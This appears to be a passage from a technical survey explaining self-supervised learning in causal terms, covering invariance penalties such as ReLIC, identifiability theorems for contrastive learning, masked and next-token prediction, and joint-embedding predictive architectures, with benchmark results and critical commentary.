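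The ImageNet-C results for each type of corruption test the causal account in more detail. The training augmentations change brightness and contrast at random, and the newer ReLIC was 59.5% accurate on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 40.6% for supervised training. On zoom blur it did worse than supervised training, at 30.5% against 38.1%. Both results fit the idea that a network withstands the interventions it was trained on. But ReLIC was also about six points better on random noise, which is not one of SimCLR's augmentations.

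### ReLICv2 and wider coverage

The newer ReLIC, which compares views using a slowly updated copy of the network, reached 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Tomasev and colleagues' own method, ReLICv2, keeps ReLIC's penalty and widens the range of views. It sometimes removes the background, using a second network that learned to find the main object without labels. It also compares four large and two small views of each photograph, while ReLIC compares two large ones. ReLICv2 reached 77.1%, above the 76.5% achieved with supervised training.

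Removing backgrounds is much closer to an intervention on the landscape than recolouring is. With two large views, background removal raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points. Going from two large views to four added 0.7 points, and including the two small views added a further 1.3, so most of the improvement came from the extra views.

Results on new kinds of images are mixed. On ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, accuracy rose from 23.8% for ReLIC to 25.9%, just below the supervised 26.6%. On ImageNet-R, it barely changed, from 23.8% to 23.9%. One would expect this pattern if removing backgrounds helps with new backgrounds but not with new artistic styles, although the extra views may also have contributed.

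Tomasev and colleagues also tried to measure the importance of the penalty, using shorter training runs of 100 passes through the data:

| Method | Original views | Extra views and background removal |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ReLIC | 61.1% | 67.5% |

They conclude that invariance is crucial, because ReLIC gained 6.4 points from the new views and SimCLR gained 1.7. But ReLIC was 3.4 points behind SimCLR with the original views and 1.3 ahead with the new ones. ReLIC's slowly updated copy and its smaller sample of other photographs may also have affected both comparisons. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that ReLIC as a whole benefits more from varied views than SimCLR does.

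Pre-training on more images did not make up for the limits of the augmentations. When Tomasev and colleagues pre-trained ReLICv2 on 300 million images from a different source, it scored lower on every robustness test than after pre-training on ImageNet. They think this is because the tests were built around ImageNet. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that more images provide more of the relevant interventions.

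### Other versions of the penalty

The same penalty can be motivated without a causal argument. *CO2* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2020), published in the same month as ReLIC, addresses the problem that contrastive learning treats all other photographs as equally different. If a batch contains two cows, the loss pushes them apart as hard as it pushes apart a cow and a car. *CO2* also uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence to make both views of a photograph agree on how similar it is to each of the others. The main difference is that *CO2* leaves the matching photograph out of the probabilities.

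Adding this penalty to MoCo, a contrastive method, raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.6% to 63.5%. Adding it to MoCo v2, an improved version, raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.0%. The success of ReLIC's penalty is weak evidence for its causal graph, because Wei and colleagues' reasoning also predicts a benefit. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about methods for recovering hidden causes, arguing that these methods rely on invariances that need not be causal.

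Other methods penalize differences between the representations themselves. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) describes VICReg as minimizing the average squared distance between the representations of two views. VICReg doesn't need comparisons with other photographs, because other terms in its loss keep each feature varied and discourage features from duplicating each other.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) puts such penalties into a common form. Each compares some property of a chosen set of hidden factors across two related observations, and the methods differ mainly in which factors are assumed to stay fixed. When the graph and the target of an intervention are known, the set commonly includes every factor except the target and its effects. If the intervention is on the landscape, for example, the set would include the animal.

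Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, extend ReLIC to adversarial attacks. Their graph adds an arrow from the image to an attacked copy, in which tiny changes to the pixels make the two views as hard to match as possible. Their penalty requires the prediction from the original image to the attacked copy, and the prediction from the copy to the image's class, to stay the same under different augmentations. With no attack, it reduces to ReLIC's penalty.

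They added both penalties to existing methods and tested them on small images. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.0% on normal images and from 37.4% to 38.9% under attack. Some gains were larger when the network moved to a new dataset. In one setting, the accuracy of a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.6% to 36.1% on normal CIFAR-100 images. But in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, one pre-training method's accuracy on heavily corrupted images fell from 47.4% to 45.1%.

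In medical images, contrastive learning may produce too much invariance, since an augmentation can alter a feature that matters for the diagnosis. *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026) therefore represents each view by a mean and a variance for every feature, and multiplies the squared difference between the two means by 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². A feature with a variance of 0.1 in both views gets a weight of 20, and one with a variance of 1 gets a weight of 2. The loss therefore penalizes differences least in the features that augmentation disturbs most. ReLIC does nearly the reverse, because it treats whatever an augmentation changes as style that the network should ignore.

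### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, drop the assumption that style is independent of content. They treat one view as the label for the other, and point out that a hidden factor such as the background can be correlated with that label. If each animal in a batch stands in different scenery, the network can match the views by scenery alone. They prove that training minimizes the worst-case risk if the batches make the label and the hidden factor independent and the hidden factor can be recovered from the view. To build such batches, they estimate the hidden factor with a generative model and group images in which it is similar. If all the animals in a batch stand on grass, for example, the network can't use the grass to tell the photographs apart. They report better results on shifted data,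 but the approach depends on estimating the hidden factor correctly without labels.

Direct tests of invariance penalties have mostly used labelled data. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) penalizes a contrastive representation for containing information about the environment. On coloured digits and tissue slides, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy in the training environments and raised it in new ones, the same trade-off as in the cow and camel calculation. The reported penalty strength was chosen after looking at the test results, so users who can't tune on test data would probably see a smaller gain.

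The choice of invariance that the penalty enforces also matters. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used a two-class version of the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the link between colour and class reverses in the test. Ordinary training was 27.2% accurate. Invariant risk minimization, which in this setting enforces an invariance belonging to the wrong causal structure, did even worse. Another method penalized the right dependence with a fixed weight and still failed to overcome the colour clue. The best method chose the invariance from the data and found the right structure in 92% of runs. Its accuracy was 45.2%, which is 18 points higher than ordinary training but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

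## What matching augmented views can recover

ReLIC's theorem guarantees that a representation is invariant, but not that it contains anything useful. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a network matches the two views of every image and spreads its outputs as evenly as possible, those outputs contain everything that the augmentations leave unchanged and nothing else.

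### Why single images are not enough

This result concerns *identifiability*, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the hidden factors, up to a specified ambiguity. Suppose that two hidden factors z₁ and z₂, say the size of an animal and the brightness of the scene, are independent and standard normal. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. Both pairs explain the images equally well, so collecting more images won't help us tell which pair is the real one. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) recounts a landmark result from 1999, which shows that recovering hidden factors from independent examples is impossible in general if the process that turns the factors into data is nonlinear.

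A second view can remove this ambiguity. If every image is paired with a copy that differs in brightness but shows an animal of the same size, z₁ is equal in the two images and both mixtures differ. A learner trained to extract what the two images share will find size, or some rescaled version of it.

### An augmented image as a counterfactual

In the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, content c and style s are lists of numbers, and an image x comes from three assignments:

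- c := f_c(u_c)
- s := f_s(c, u_s)
- x := f(c, s)

The noise terms u_c and u_s are independent. Content may influence style, as the animal influences the landscape in the photographer's model, but not the reverse. Augmentation makes a second view, x̃ = f(c, s̃), by keeping c and giving new values to a randomly chosen subset of the style factors. A flip, for instance, changes positions but not colours.

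This makes the second view a counterfactual. Suppose style follows the rule s := 0.5c + u_s, and a photograph has content c = 2 and style s = 1.3, so u_s = 0.3. Augmentation changes the rule to s := 0.5c + u_s + u_A, where u_A is a separate random number. If u_A is −0.8, running the model with the original noise gives a style of 0.5, and the new image is f(2, 0.5). The intervention is soft because the new style still depends on the original content and noise.

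Interpreting augmented views as counterfactuals assumes that content causes style. If the landscape determined which animals live there, a picture of the same cow on sand would not be the counterfactual. The causal model is a way of understanding augmentation, but the proof doesn't need it, because the theorem allows content and style to be related in any way as long as the two views share the content.

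### The theorem

Let g(x) be the network's output for input x. The output *block-identifies* the content c if g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. Suppose the content consists of an animal's size and leg length. A network that outputs their sum and difference meets the definition, because we can recover size and leg length from those two numbers. A network that outputs only size fails because leg length can't be recovered. Adding a tenth of the brightness to both the sum and the difference also fails, because the output then depends on style.

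The network outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each content factor, and training minimizes

E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²] − H(g(x))

The first term, *alignment*, is the average squared distance between the outputs for two views of an image. H is the differential entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs fill the available space. Its maximum here is 0, which only a uniform distribution reaches. According to the theorem, any smooth g that minimizes this objective block-identifies the content.

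Ordinary contrastive learning does roughly the same thing, because the term that pushes different images apart estimates the entropy when there are enough images to compare. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that alignment is enough on its own if the network is invertible, since an invertible network can't discard information. However, popular methods such as SimCLR don't use invertible networks, which are hard to scale to large images.

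### How the proof works

The proof first shows that a perfect solution exists. Because f is invertible, some function recovers c from the image. Another function can then replace the first content factor with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases that have the same value of the first, and so on. The resulting numbers are uniform, so their entropy is 0. They are also the same for both views, so the alignment term is 0.

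Neither term of the objective can be negative, so every other minimizer must also score 0 on both. It therefore gives the two views identical outputs with probability 1, and its outputs are uniformly distributed.

Suppose the output of such a network depended on a style factor such as brightness. At some point, a small change in brightness would change the output. Because everything is smooth, the output would keep rising or keep falling over a short range around that point, even for slightly different animals and scenes. Pairs of views with brightnesses at opposite ends of the range would then get different outputs. The assumptions ensure that such pairs occur with positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. Even if an output includes only 0.01 times the brightness, the alignment term is at least 0.0001 when the squared difference in brightness between views averages 1, so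 the solution is not a minimum.

Even when the output depends only on content, it could still merge different content values. Suppose a single content factor c is uniform between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 2c when c is below ½ and 2 − 2c when it is above. The outputs are uniform and identical across views, yet c = 0.3 and c = 0.7 both give 0.6. The theorem excludes this function because it has a kink at ½. A smooth version would have to level off at the turning point, which would concentrate outputs near that value and make their distribution non-uniform. The proof uses a general form of this argument.

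The smoothness condition excludes many networks, including those that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces joined at kinks. They can represent the fold exactly, so this last step doesn't strictly apply to them.

### What the theorem requires of images

Photographs can violate each of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible violation |
|---|---|
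| The process that makes images is smooth and invertible | Long grass hides the hooves, so different animals could give the same picture |
| The factors are continuous, and every combination of them is possible | Nothing lies between a cow and a camel |
| The same process could have made the augmented image | Recolouring turns the grass blue |
| Every style factor sometimes changes, freely enough to take any nearby value | Recolouring shifts the hues of animal and grass together |
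| The number of content factors is known | It depends on the augmentations, and nobody can count it directly |
| Data are unlimited and training finds the exact minimum | Training stops at an approximate solution |

If a recolouring augmentation rotates all the hues in a picture by the same angle, the hues of the animal and the grass both change, but the difference between them does not. That difference would count as content, although each hue on its own is style.

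The theorem's restriction to continuous factors matters because von Kügelgen and colleagues use it to explain why SimCLR classifies photographs well. They argue that an object's class is content under SimCLR's augmentations, but class is discrete. They expect the result to hold more broadly than they have proved.

They also suggest why training on two augmented views usually works better than pairing an original with one augmented view. If augmentation changes a style factor 75% of the time, two augmented copies differ in that factor about 94% of the time, compared with 75% for an original and one augmented copy.

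*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* holds that minimizing the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee generalization and that invariance needs a separate penalty. This is compatible with the theorem, which applies only to a perfect solution. If both views of every photograph have exactly the same representation, swapping the augmentations changes none of the matching probabilities, and ReLIC's penalty is already zero. In real training, the loss can be low while the outputs still vary with style, so the penalty can make a difference.

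### Simulations with known factors

To test the theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated data from five content factors and five style factors, which they mixed with a random invertible network. They trained a second network contrastively and then tried to predict the true factors from its five outputs. R² is the share of the variation in the true factors that these predictions explain:

| Chance that each style factor changes | Factors correlated within content and within style | Content influences style | R² for content | R² for style |
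|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The network recovered nearly all the content in every case, and the kinks did no visible harm. The rise in the style score has two causes, although it looks like a failure.

When the content factors are correlated, fewer than five numbers can describe them almost completely. The network then uses its spare outputs to encode style, because this raises the entropy. The same thing happens when a network has more outputs than there are content factors. A network with too few outputs keeps only a mixture of some of the content. A user who doesn't know the number of content factors can therefore end up with a representation that includes style or one that loses content.

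When content influences style, a network's outputs can partly predict style even if they contain no information about it beyond what the content implies. The simulation's settings imply that content explains about 78% of the variation in style on average, if the factors are otherwise independent. Daunhawer and colleagues found an R² of 0.79 in this case, so the network had probably encoded almost no additional information about style.

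The theorem also allows h to be so complicated that a simple classifier couldn't use the outputs. In the simulations, though, a linear regression recovered the content with an R² of at least 0.97.

### Rendered objects

For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-generated images. Each image shows a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head under a coloured spotlight. Ten other factors describe the position, rotation and hue of the object, the position and hue of the spotlight, and the hue of the background. The object's class, the spotlight and the background are independent of one another, but they influence the object's other properties. For example, a hare tends to match the colours around it.

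They trained a network with SimCLR's loss, making the views either with ordinary augmentations or by changing the hidden factors directly and using the corresponding image. The class column shows the accuracy of a linear classifier, for which guessing would give 0.14, and the other columns show R²:

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
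|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Positions changed directly | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
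| Positions and hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Large crops keep at least 80% of the picture, while small ones can keep as little as 8%. Neither changes the background colour, which is nearly enough to match two views of the same picture. With small crops, the network apparently learned only this colour. Colour distortion removes this cue, and combining it with crops raises class accuracy to 0.97 or more. SimCLR likewise needs both augmentations to do well on ImageNet.

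These results support the idea that augmentations determine what a network learns, but they don't fit the theorem well. Cropping and recolouring don't change an object's class, so class is content in every row and the network should have recovered it every time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the augmentations introduced new features for the network to use as shortcuts. Colour distortion, for instance, produces combinations of colours that the original images never contain.

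They also conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content, but the network evidently kept a good deal of other information. Given how the images were generated, class alone would predict rotation with an R² of about 0.28, well below the 0.74 and 0.56 in their table. The position of the spotlight is independent of class, yet its R² reaches 0.93.

Changing the factors directly comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. The network then always preserved class, but it still lost other content. When only the positions change, rotation and the spotlight's hue are content, but the R² was 0.29 for rotation, about what class alone would give, and 0.00 for the spotlight's hue. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say this is probably because training compares each image with a limited number of others, so once a few factors are enough to tell those images apart, the rest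 are redundant. Some of the missing content was still present one layer earlier. When they changed only the hues, the R² for one coordinate of the object's position was 0.15 in the final output and 0.88 in the layer before it.

The pattern also appears with Barlow Twins, whose loss penalizes redundant features instead of comparing different images as SimCLR's does. Accuracy for class was 0.48 with colour distortion, 0.17 with large crops and 0.87 with both. A test on more than a million photographs of objects moved by a robot arm was less informative. Colour distortion alone again removed most of the information about colour, but the score for an object's shape was close to zero with every choice of augmentations. The photographs were small, and even a network trained with labels on unaltered images reached only 0.25 for shape.

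### Recovering individual factors

The theorem recovers content only as a block, and it requires the content to be exactly the same in both views. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that contrastive learning can recover all the factors even if they all change slightly between views. This result requires stronger assumptions about how the factors vary. The factors z must be uniform on a sphere, and the probability density of the second view's factors z̃ given z must be proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This density is highest when z̃ = z and falls off equally in every direction, faster if κ is large.

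They show that with unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the network's matching probabilities agree with this density. The dot product of any two representations is then proportional to the dot product of their true factors. Only rotations and reflections of the sphere, combined with any change of scale, preserve this proportionality, so the network recovers the factors up to those transformations. A linear classifier can then use any factor directly, which the theorem about content does not guarantee.

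The recovered factors may still be rotated, because the views differ equally in every direction and so don't identify the original axes. Zimmermann and colleagues remove this ambiguity for factors distributed uniformly over a region such as a box. For example, if large changes tend to affect only a few factors at once and the loss measures distance in the corresponding way, the network recovers each factor up to order, sign and scale.

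In simulations with ten factors, linear predictions of the factors from the representation had an R² above 98%, even when the data broke the assumptions about how factors vary. Recovering individual factors depended more on those assumptions. The average correlation with the true factors was 98.6% or higher when the assumptions held, but between 44% and 60% when the network's outputs had no bounds and either the true or the assumed changes in the factors were equally likely in every direction. Accuracy also fell sharply once different images were more alike than two views of one image, because the network could no longer match views of the same image.

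### Different sensors and partial views

Both theorems assume that the same process f makes the two views, which is false for a photograph and its caption. Daunhawer and colleagues drop this assumption. Each kind of data has its own process, its own network and some factors that affect only that kind of data, such as the camera angle for a photograph or the phrasing for a caption. They prove that training still recovers the shared content as a block. In their simulations, the R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content and 0.00 for the factors specific to one kind of data.

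Daunhawer and colleagues also paired rendered images with short descriptions. The text always matched the image on the object's shape and rough position, but only loosely on its colour. Networks with at least three or four outputs learned shape and position well, and those with more outputs also learned colour. The networks kept little information about the background and lighting, which the text never mentioned, but they kept some about phrasing, probably because phrasing is a discrete factor. The researchers conclude that without a limit on its size, a network will learn anything the two sources have in common, whether or not it is always the same in both. A network trained on captions that often mention the pasture is therefore likely to learn about pastures.

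Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, relax the assumption that every view depends on all the shared factors, and allow any number of views. They prove that contrastive learning can recover the factors that any group of views has in common. Suppose one sensor responds to factors 1, 2 and 3, another to 2, 3 and 4, and another to 3, 4 and 5. Contrastive learning can recover factors 2 and 3 as a block from the first two sensors, and factor 3 on its own from all three.

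The simplest way to do this would be to train separate networks for every pair of views. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a version that uses only one network per view and learns which outputs to compare for each pair.

### Pairs that differ unpredictably

Consecutive video frames are natural pairs, and the differences between them are more realistic than recolouring but harder to model. A car at a junction may turn left or right, so its possible later positions form separate groups instead of staying at the old position or spreading evenly around it. Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues argue in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) that existing methods tend to discard features that change in this way, because the second view is easier to predict without them.

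Their method, AdaSSL, drops the assumption that the differences follow a simple pattern with a constant spread. It adds a variable r for whatever the first view can't predict about the second, such as which way the driver decided to turn. The network then predicts the second view from the first view and r together. Because r could simply copy the second view, training also penalizes it for containing too much information. The justification comes from an identity for mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

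I(f(x); f(x⁺)) = I(f(x), r; f(x⁺)) − I(r; f(x⁺) | f(x))

Here f is the network and x⁺ is the second view. The first term on the right rewards good predictions made with the help of r, and the second subtracts what r contributed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem can arise even when the amount of noise that changes the hidden factors is constant. Many contrastive methods place their representations on a sphere. If the hidden factors can vary without limit in flat space, mapping them onto a sphere stretches some regions more than others, so the same amount of noise looks larger for some images than for others. In tests on videos, AdaSSL retained information about objects' random accelerations that the comparison methods discarded, and it classified the objects just as accurately.

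## Masked and next-token prediction as inference of hidden causes

Masked and next-token prediction train a network to predict one part of an example from another. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) They need only one copy of each example, whereas contrastive learning needs pairs of views, and the choice of pairs determines what the network keeps. In the causal explanation, predicting parts helps with later tasks because the parts often share a cause. A camel's legs and back both look as they do because the animal is a camel, so a network that predicts the back from the legs has to use what the legs reveal about the animal.

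### Predicting a hump from the legs

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and someone covers the top half of every picture. The covered half shows a hump in 90% of camel pictures and 10% of cow pictures, since some cattle have humps too. Suppose also that, for a given kind of animal, the legs carry no further information about the hump. If the legs indicate a camel with probability p, the best estimate of the chance of a hump is

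0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If a network trained to predict humps outputs 74% for a picture, it has in effect inferred that p is 80%, even though it was trained without labels for which pictures show camels. The class probability is a linear function of the network's output, so a few labelled pictures are enough to fit the conversion.

This fails if humps are equally common in both animals, because the best prediction is then the same for every picture. It also fails to separate cows from horses if both show a hump 10% of the time. The network would also have to predict something else, such as horns.

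Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, prove the general version. Let X₁ be the visible part, X₂ the hidden part and Y the class. If X₁ and X₂ are independent given Y, the best prediction of X₂ is

E[X₂ | X₁] = sum over classes y of P(Y = y | X₁) × E[X₂ | Y = y]

The prediction is a mixture of the average hidden parts of the classes, weighted by the class probabilities. A linear function can recover those weights if no class's average is a combination of the others. (With two classes, one number is enough because the probabilities sum to 1.)

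The theorem also applies when X₁ causes the class Y and Y causes X₂, instead of Y causing both parts, because the same independence holds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed such a case, in which risk factors cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms.

### How many labels this saves

With k classes and n labelled examples, the excess error over the best predictor shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n. A linear model on 10,000 raw features would need a number of labels proportional to 10,000. With ten classes, a model on the learned representation needs about a thousandth as many, ignoring constants and logarithms.

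Exact independence is rare. In most photographs, grass in the bottom half continues into the top half, whatever the animal. Lee and colleagues therefore allow an additional hidden variable Z with m possible values, such as the landscape, and require only approximate independence given Y and Z. If the classifier uses the km most important directions of the representation, its error is at most about

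σ²km/n + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, and β measures how strongly the hidden part depends on Y and Z. ε_pre is the error from imperfect training on the prediction task. ε_CI² is the average squared difference between the best prediction of X₂ from X₁ and the best prediction that uses X₁ only to infer Y and Z.

More labels reduce only the first term. With two animals and four landscapes, including the landscape in Z raises km from 2 to 8, so the guarantee requires four times as many labels. Leaving the landscape out of Z makes ε_CI larger, and no number of labels removes that error unless fine-tuning changes the representation. The network is the same in both cases and represents the landscape.

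In simulations, the error rose with both the number of classes and the dependence between the two parts. Lee and colleagues also tested American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. They trained a network to fill in the face from the rest of the picture, then fitted a linear model that predicted the year from the filled-in face. This worked better than training ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the year from the rest of the picture. Hairstyles and clothes change over the years, as do film and printing, so the experiment does not show which shared cause the network used. Lee and colleagues describe approximate independence as sufficient for prediction to help, and leave open whether prediction also helps for other reasons.

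### How much to mask

A masked autoencoder hides random patches of an image and learns to reconstruct them. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, argue that the amount of masking and the size of the patches determine which hidden causes the autoencoder recovers. In their model, high-level variables such as the kind of object cause lower-level ones such as texture, which cause the pixels. For every mask, there is a smallest set of hidden variables that carries all the information shared by the visible and masked parts of the image. They prove that, under their assumptions, training recovers these variables up to a one-to-one transformation.

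Take an image of an animal, divided into four patches. The animal determines the head and the legs, the head determines an ear patch and an eye patch, and the legs determine a front patch and a back patch.

- If the mask hides only the ear, the eye is the best guide to it, and the shared variable is the head.
- If it hides the ear and the eye, the legs are the only guide, and the shared variable is the animal.
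- If it hides everything except the ear, the ear and the hidden eye again share the head.

Both very light and very heavy masking therefore lead to lower-level variables. Moderate masking helps only if it hides the right patches. Of the six ways to hide two patches out of four, only two separate the head from the legs. Masking larger blocks makes this separation more likely, because one block can cover the whole head.

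Kong and colleagues pre-trained networks on ImageNet with different shares of each image masked. Accuracy is for a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, detection is a standard precision score on another collection of photographs, and shape bias measures how far a network relies on shape and not texture:

| Share masked | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Detection | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
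| 10% | 47.5% | 14.6% | 30.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 18.7% | 32.4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 22.4% | 34.9 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 25.2% | 39.7 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 19.1% | 37.2 | 0.20 |

Every score peaks at 75% masking, which is consistent with the theory. But many theories would predict a peak somewhere, since the task is trivial with almost nothing hidden and too hard with almost everything hidden. The more distinctive claim is that 90% masking produces low-level features like those from 10% masking, and the support for this is modest. Shape bias falls at 90% but stays closer to its value at 75% than at 10%, and the network trained with 90% masking still beats the one trained with 50% on both ImageNet accuracy and detection.

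Larger blocks did help. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.0% and then 73.3% as the side of each masked block grew from 8 to 16 to 32 pixels. (The paper's text describes a large drop at 32 pixels, which contradicts its own table.)

The proof assumes that every step in the hierarchy is invertible, so that any patch determines all the causes above it. For example, a patch of ear would have to reveal the whole animal, but real patches often don't.

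A model trained by masked prediction can also identify the cause of each example but get the frequency of the causes wrong. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) consider a collection that mixes two kinds of material, such as computer code and prose. Suppose half the collection is code, but the model assumes 40%. If the visible symbols are a million times more likely in code than in prose, the probability that the text is code is above 99.999% with either figure. The error hardly affects the loss, so training barely corrects it. In a simulation with sequences of 63 symbols, 31 of them visible, they calculated that halving such an error would take about 1.1 billion training steps. It took 776 steps when one in ten masks left only one symbol visible.

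### Concepts behind the next token

For next-token prediction, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a list of discrete hidden concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the preceding text x and the next token y:

P(x, y) = sum over c of P(x | c) × P(y | c) × P(c)

The concepts may cause one another in any pattern without loops. The text and the next token are independent given the concepts, as the legs and the hump were given the animal. A language model turns x into a representation f(x) and compares this with a stored vector for each possible token. If the model predicts the next token perfectly, then approximately

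f(x) = A × [log P(c | x)] + b

where the list in brackets has one entry for every combination of concept values, and A and b are constants. This would help explain why researchers can often read a concept from a language model with a linear classifier, or change the concept by adding a fixed vector.

The approximation depends on several conditions:

- The vectors for different tokens must be varied enough, which is almost always true of a trained model.
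- The text and the next token together must nearly determine the concepts.
- For a suitable set of tokens, swapping one for another must hardly change the probabilities of the concepts, either with or without the preceding text.

The last condition requires the differences between tokens to be small, but the matrix A is built from those differences, so the result is informative only if the remaining error shrinks faster than they do. The representation also need not determine every probability, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations and a typical representation has only a few thousand numbers.

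In simulations with known concepts, a linear classifier recovered them more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, whether the concepts had few or many causal links. The simulated task was to predict one variable from all the others, which is closer to masked prediction than to next-token prediction.

Nobody knows the full list of concepts behind real text, so the tests on language models are indirect. Liu and colleagues tested 27 pairs that each differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in gender. In several model families, including Llama and DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two representations pointed in nearly the same direction as the weights of a classifier for that concept. It matched the weights of classifiers for other concepts much less closely. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the classifiers were trained on the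 same pairs, and the weights of a classifier that separates two groups tend to point from one group to the other however the representation arose.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts a representation of the missing or next part instead of its pixels, so it does not have to reproduce irrelevant detail. But because the network also produces the target, it could make every prediction perfect by giving all inputs the same representation. JEPA training therefore adds a term that keeps the representations varied. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that next-token prediction does not reward identical representations, since a model that used them could only guess from overall token frequencies.

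This term does not ensure that the network keeps useful information. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on a million short sequences of a moving dot. The networks ignored the background noise and tracked the dot when the noise changed in every frame, but they failed to track the dot when each sequence had its own fixed background. Copying the background gives perfect predictions within a sequence and varied representations across sequences, so it satisfies both parts of the objective. A network trained to reconstruct the pixels tracked the dot in both cases, except at the highest noise levels. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reproduced the failure with a newer JEPA and a simulated robot. With fixed noise, a linear model could no longer recover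 the position of the robot's gripper or the block.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, explain this by treating features as a set. They prove that, among the sets that exactly fill the representation, ideal training selects the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. Suppose a traffic light changes at random and determines whether a cyclist rides or stops at the next step. Together, the light and cyclist take up two bits and carry one bit of information about their next state, so the light can be worth keeping even though it is unpredictable. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features did become easier to recover when they helped to predict others. However, a fixed two-bit background carries two bits of information about its next state, so it displaces both the light and the cyclist if the representation has room for only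 two bits.

Under stronger assumptions, a JEPA can recover all the hidden factors. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers independent, normally distributed factors that are correlated between two views. If that correlation is 0.9, for example, a linear function of the factors has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one about 0.73. Matching the views therefore favours linear functions, and the network recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. In images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm, the recovered factors had an R² of 0.95 when the joint angles met these assumptions, but never more than 0.5 on movements from a trained controller. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to factors such as rotations and finds that the result for normal distributions does not hold for all of them.

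### When the shared cause is the camera or the source

All parts of a photograph share a camera, and all parts of a document share an author and a source. These are real causes, and inferring them helps a model predict a missing part even if they are irrelevant to the later task. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent writing style as well as sentiment, and their theorem does not distinguish between the two.

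Such a cause can strongly affect how models represent medical images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models pre-trained on tissue slides. The medical centre that had prepared a slide could be predicted from their representations more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. Errors in classifying cancers came from confusing them with other cancers from the same centre. The comparison does not isolate the effect of predictive training, so other pre-training methods may produce the same result.

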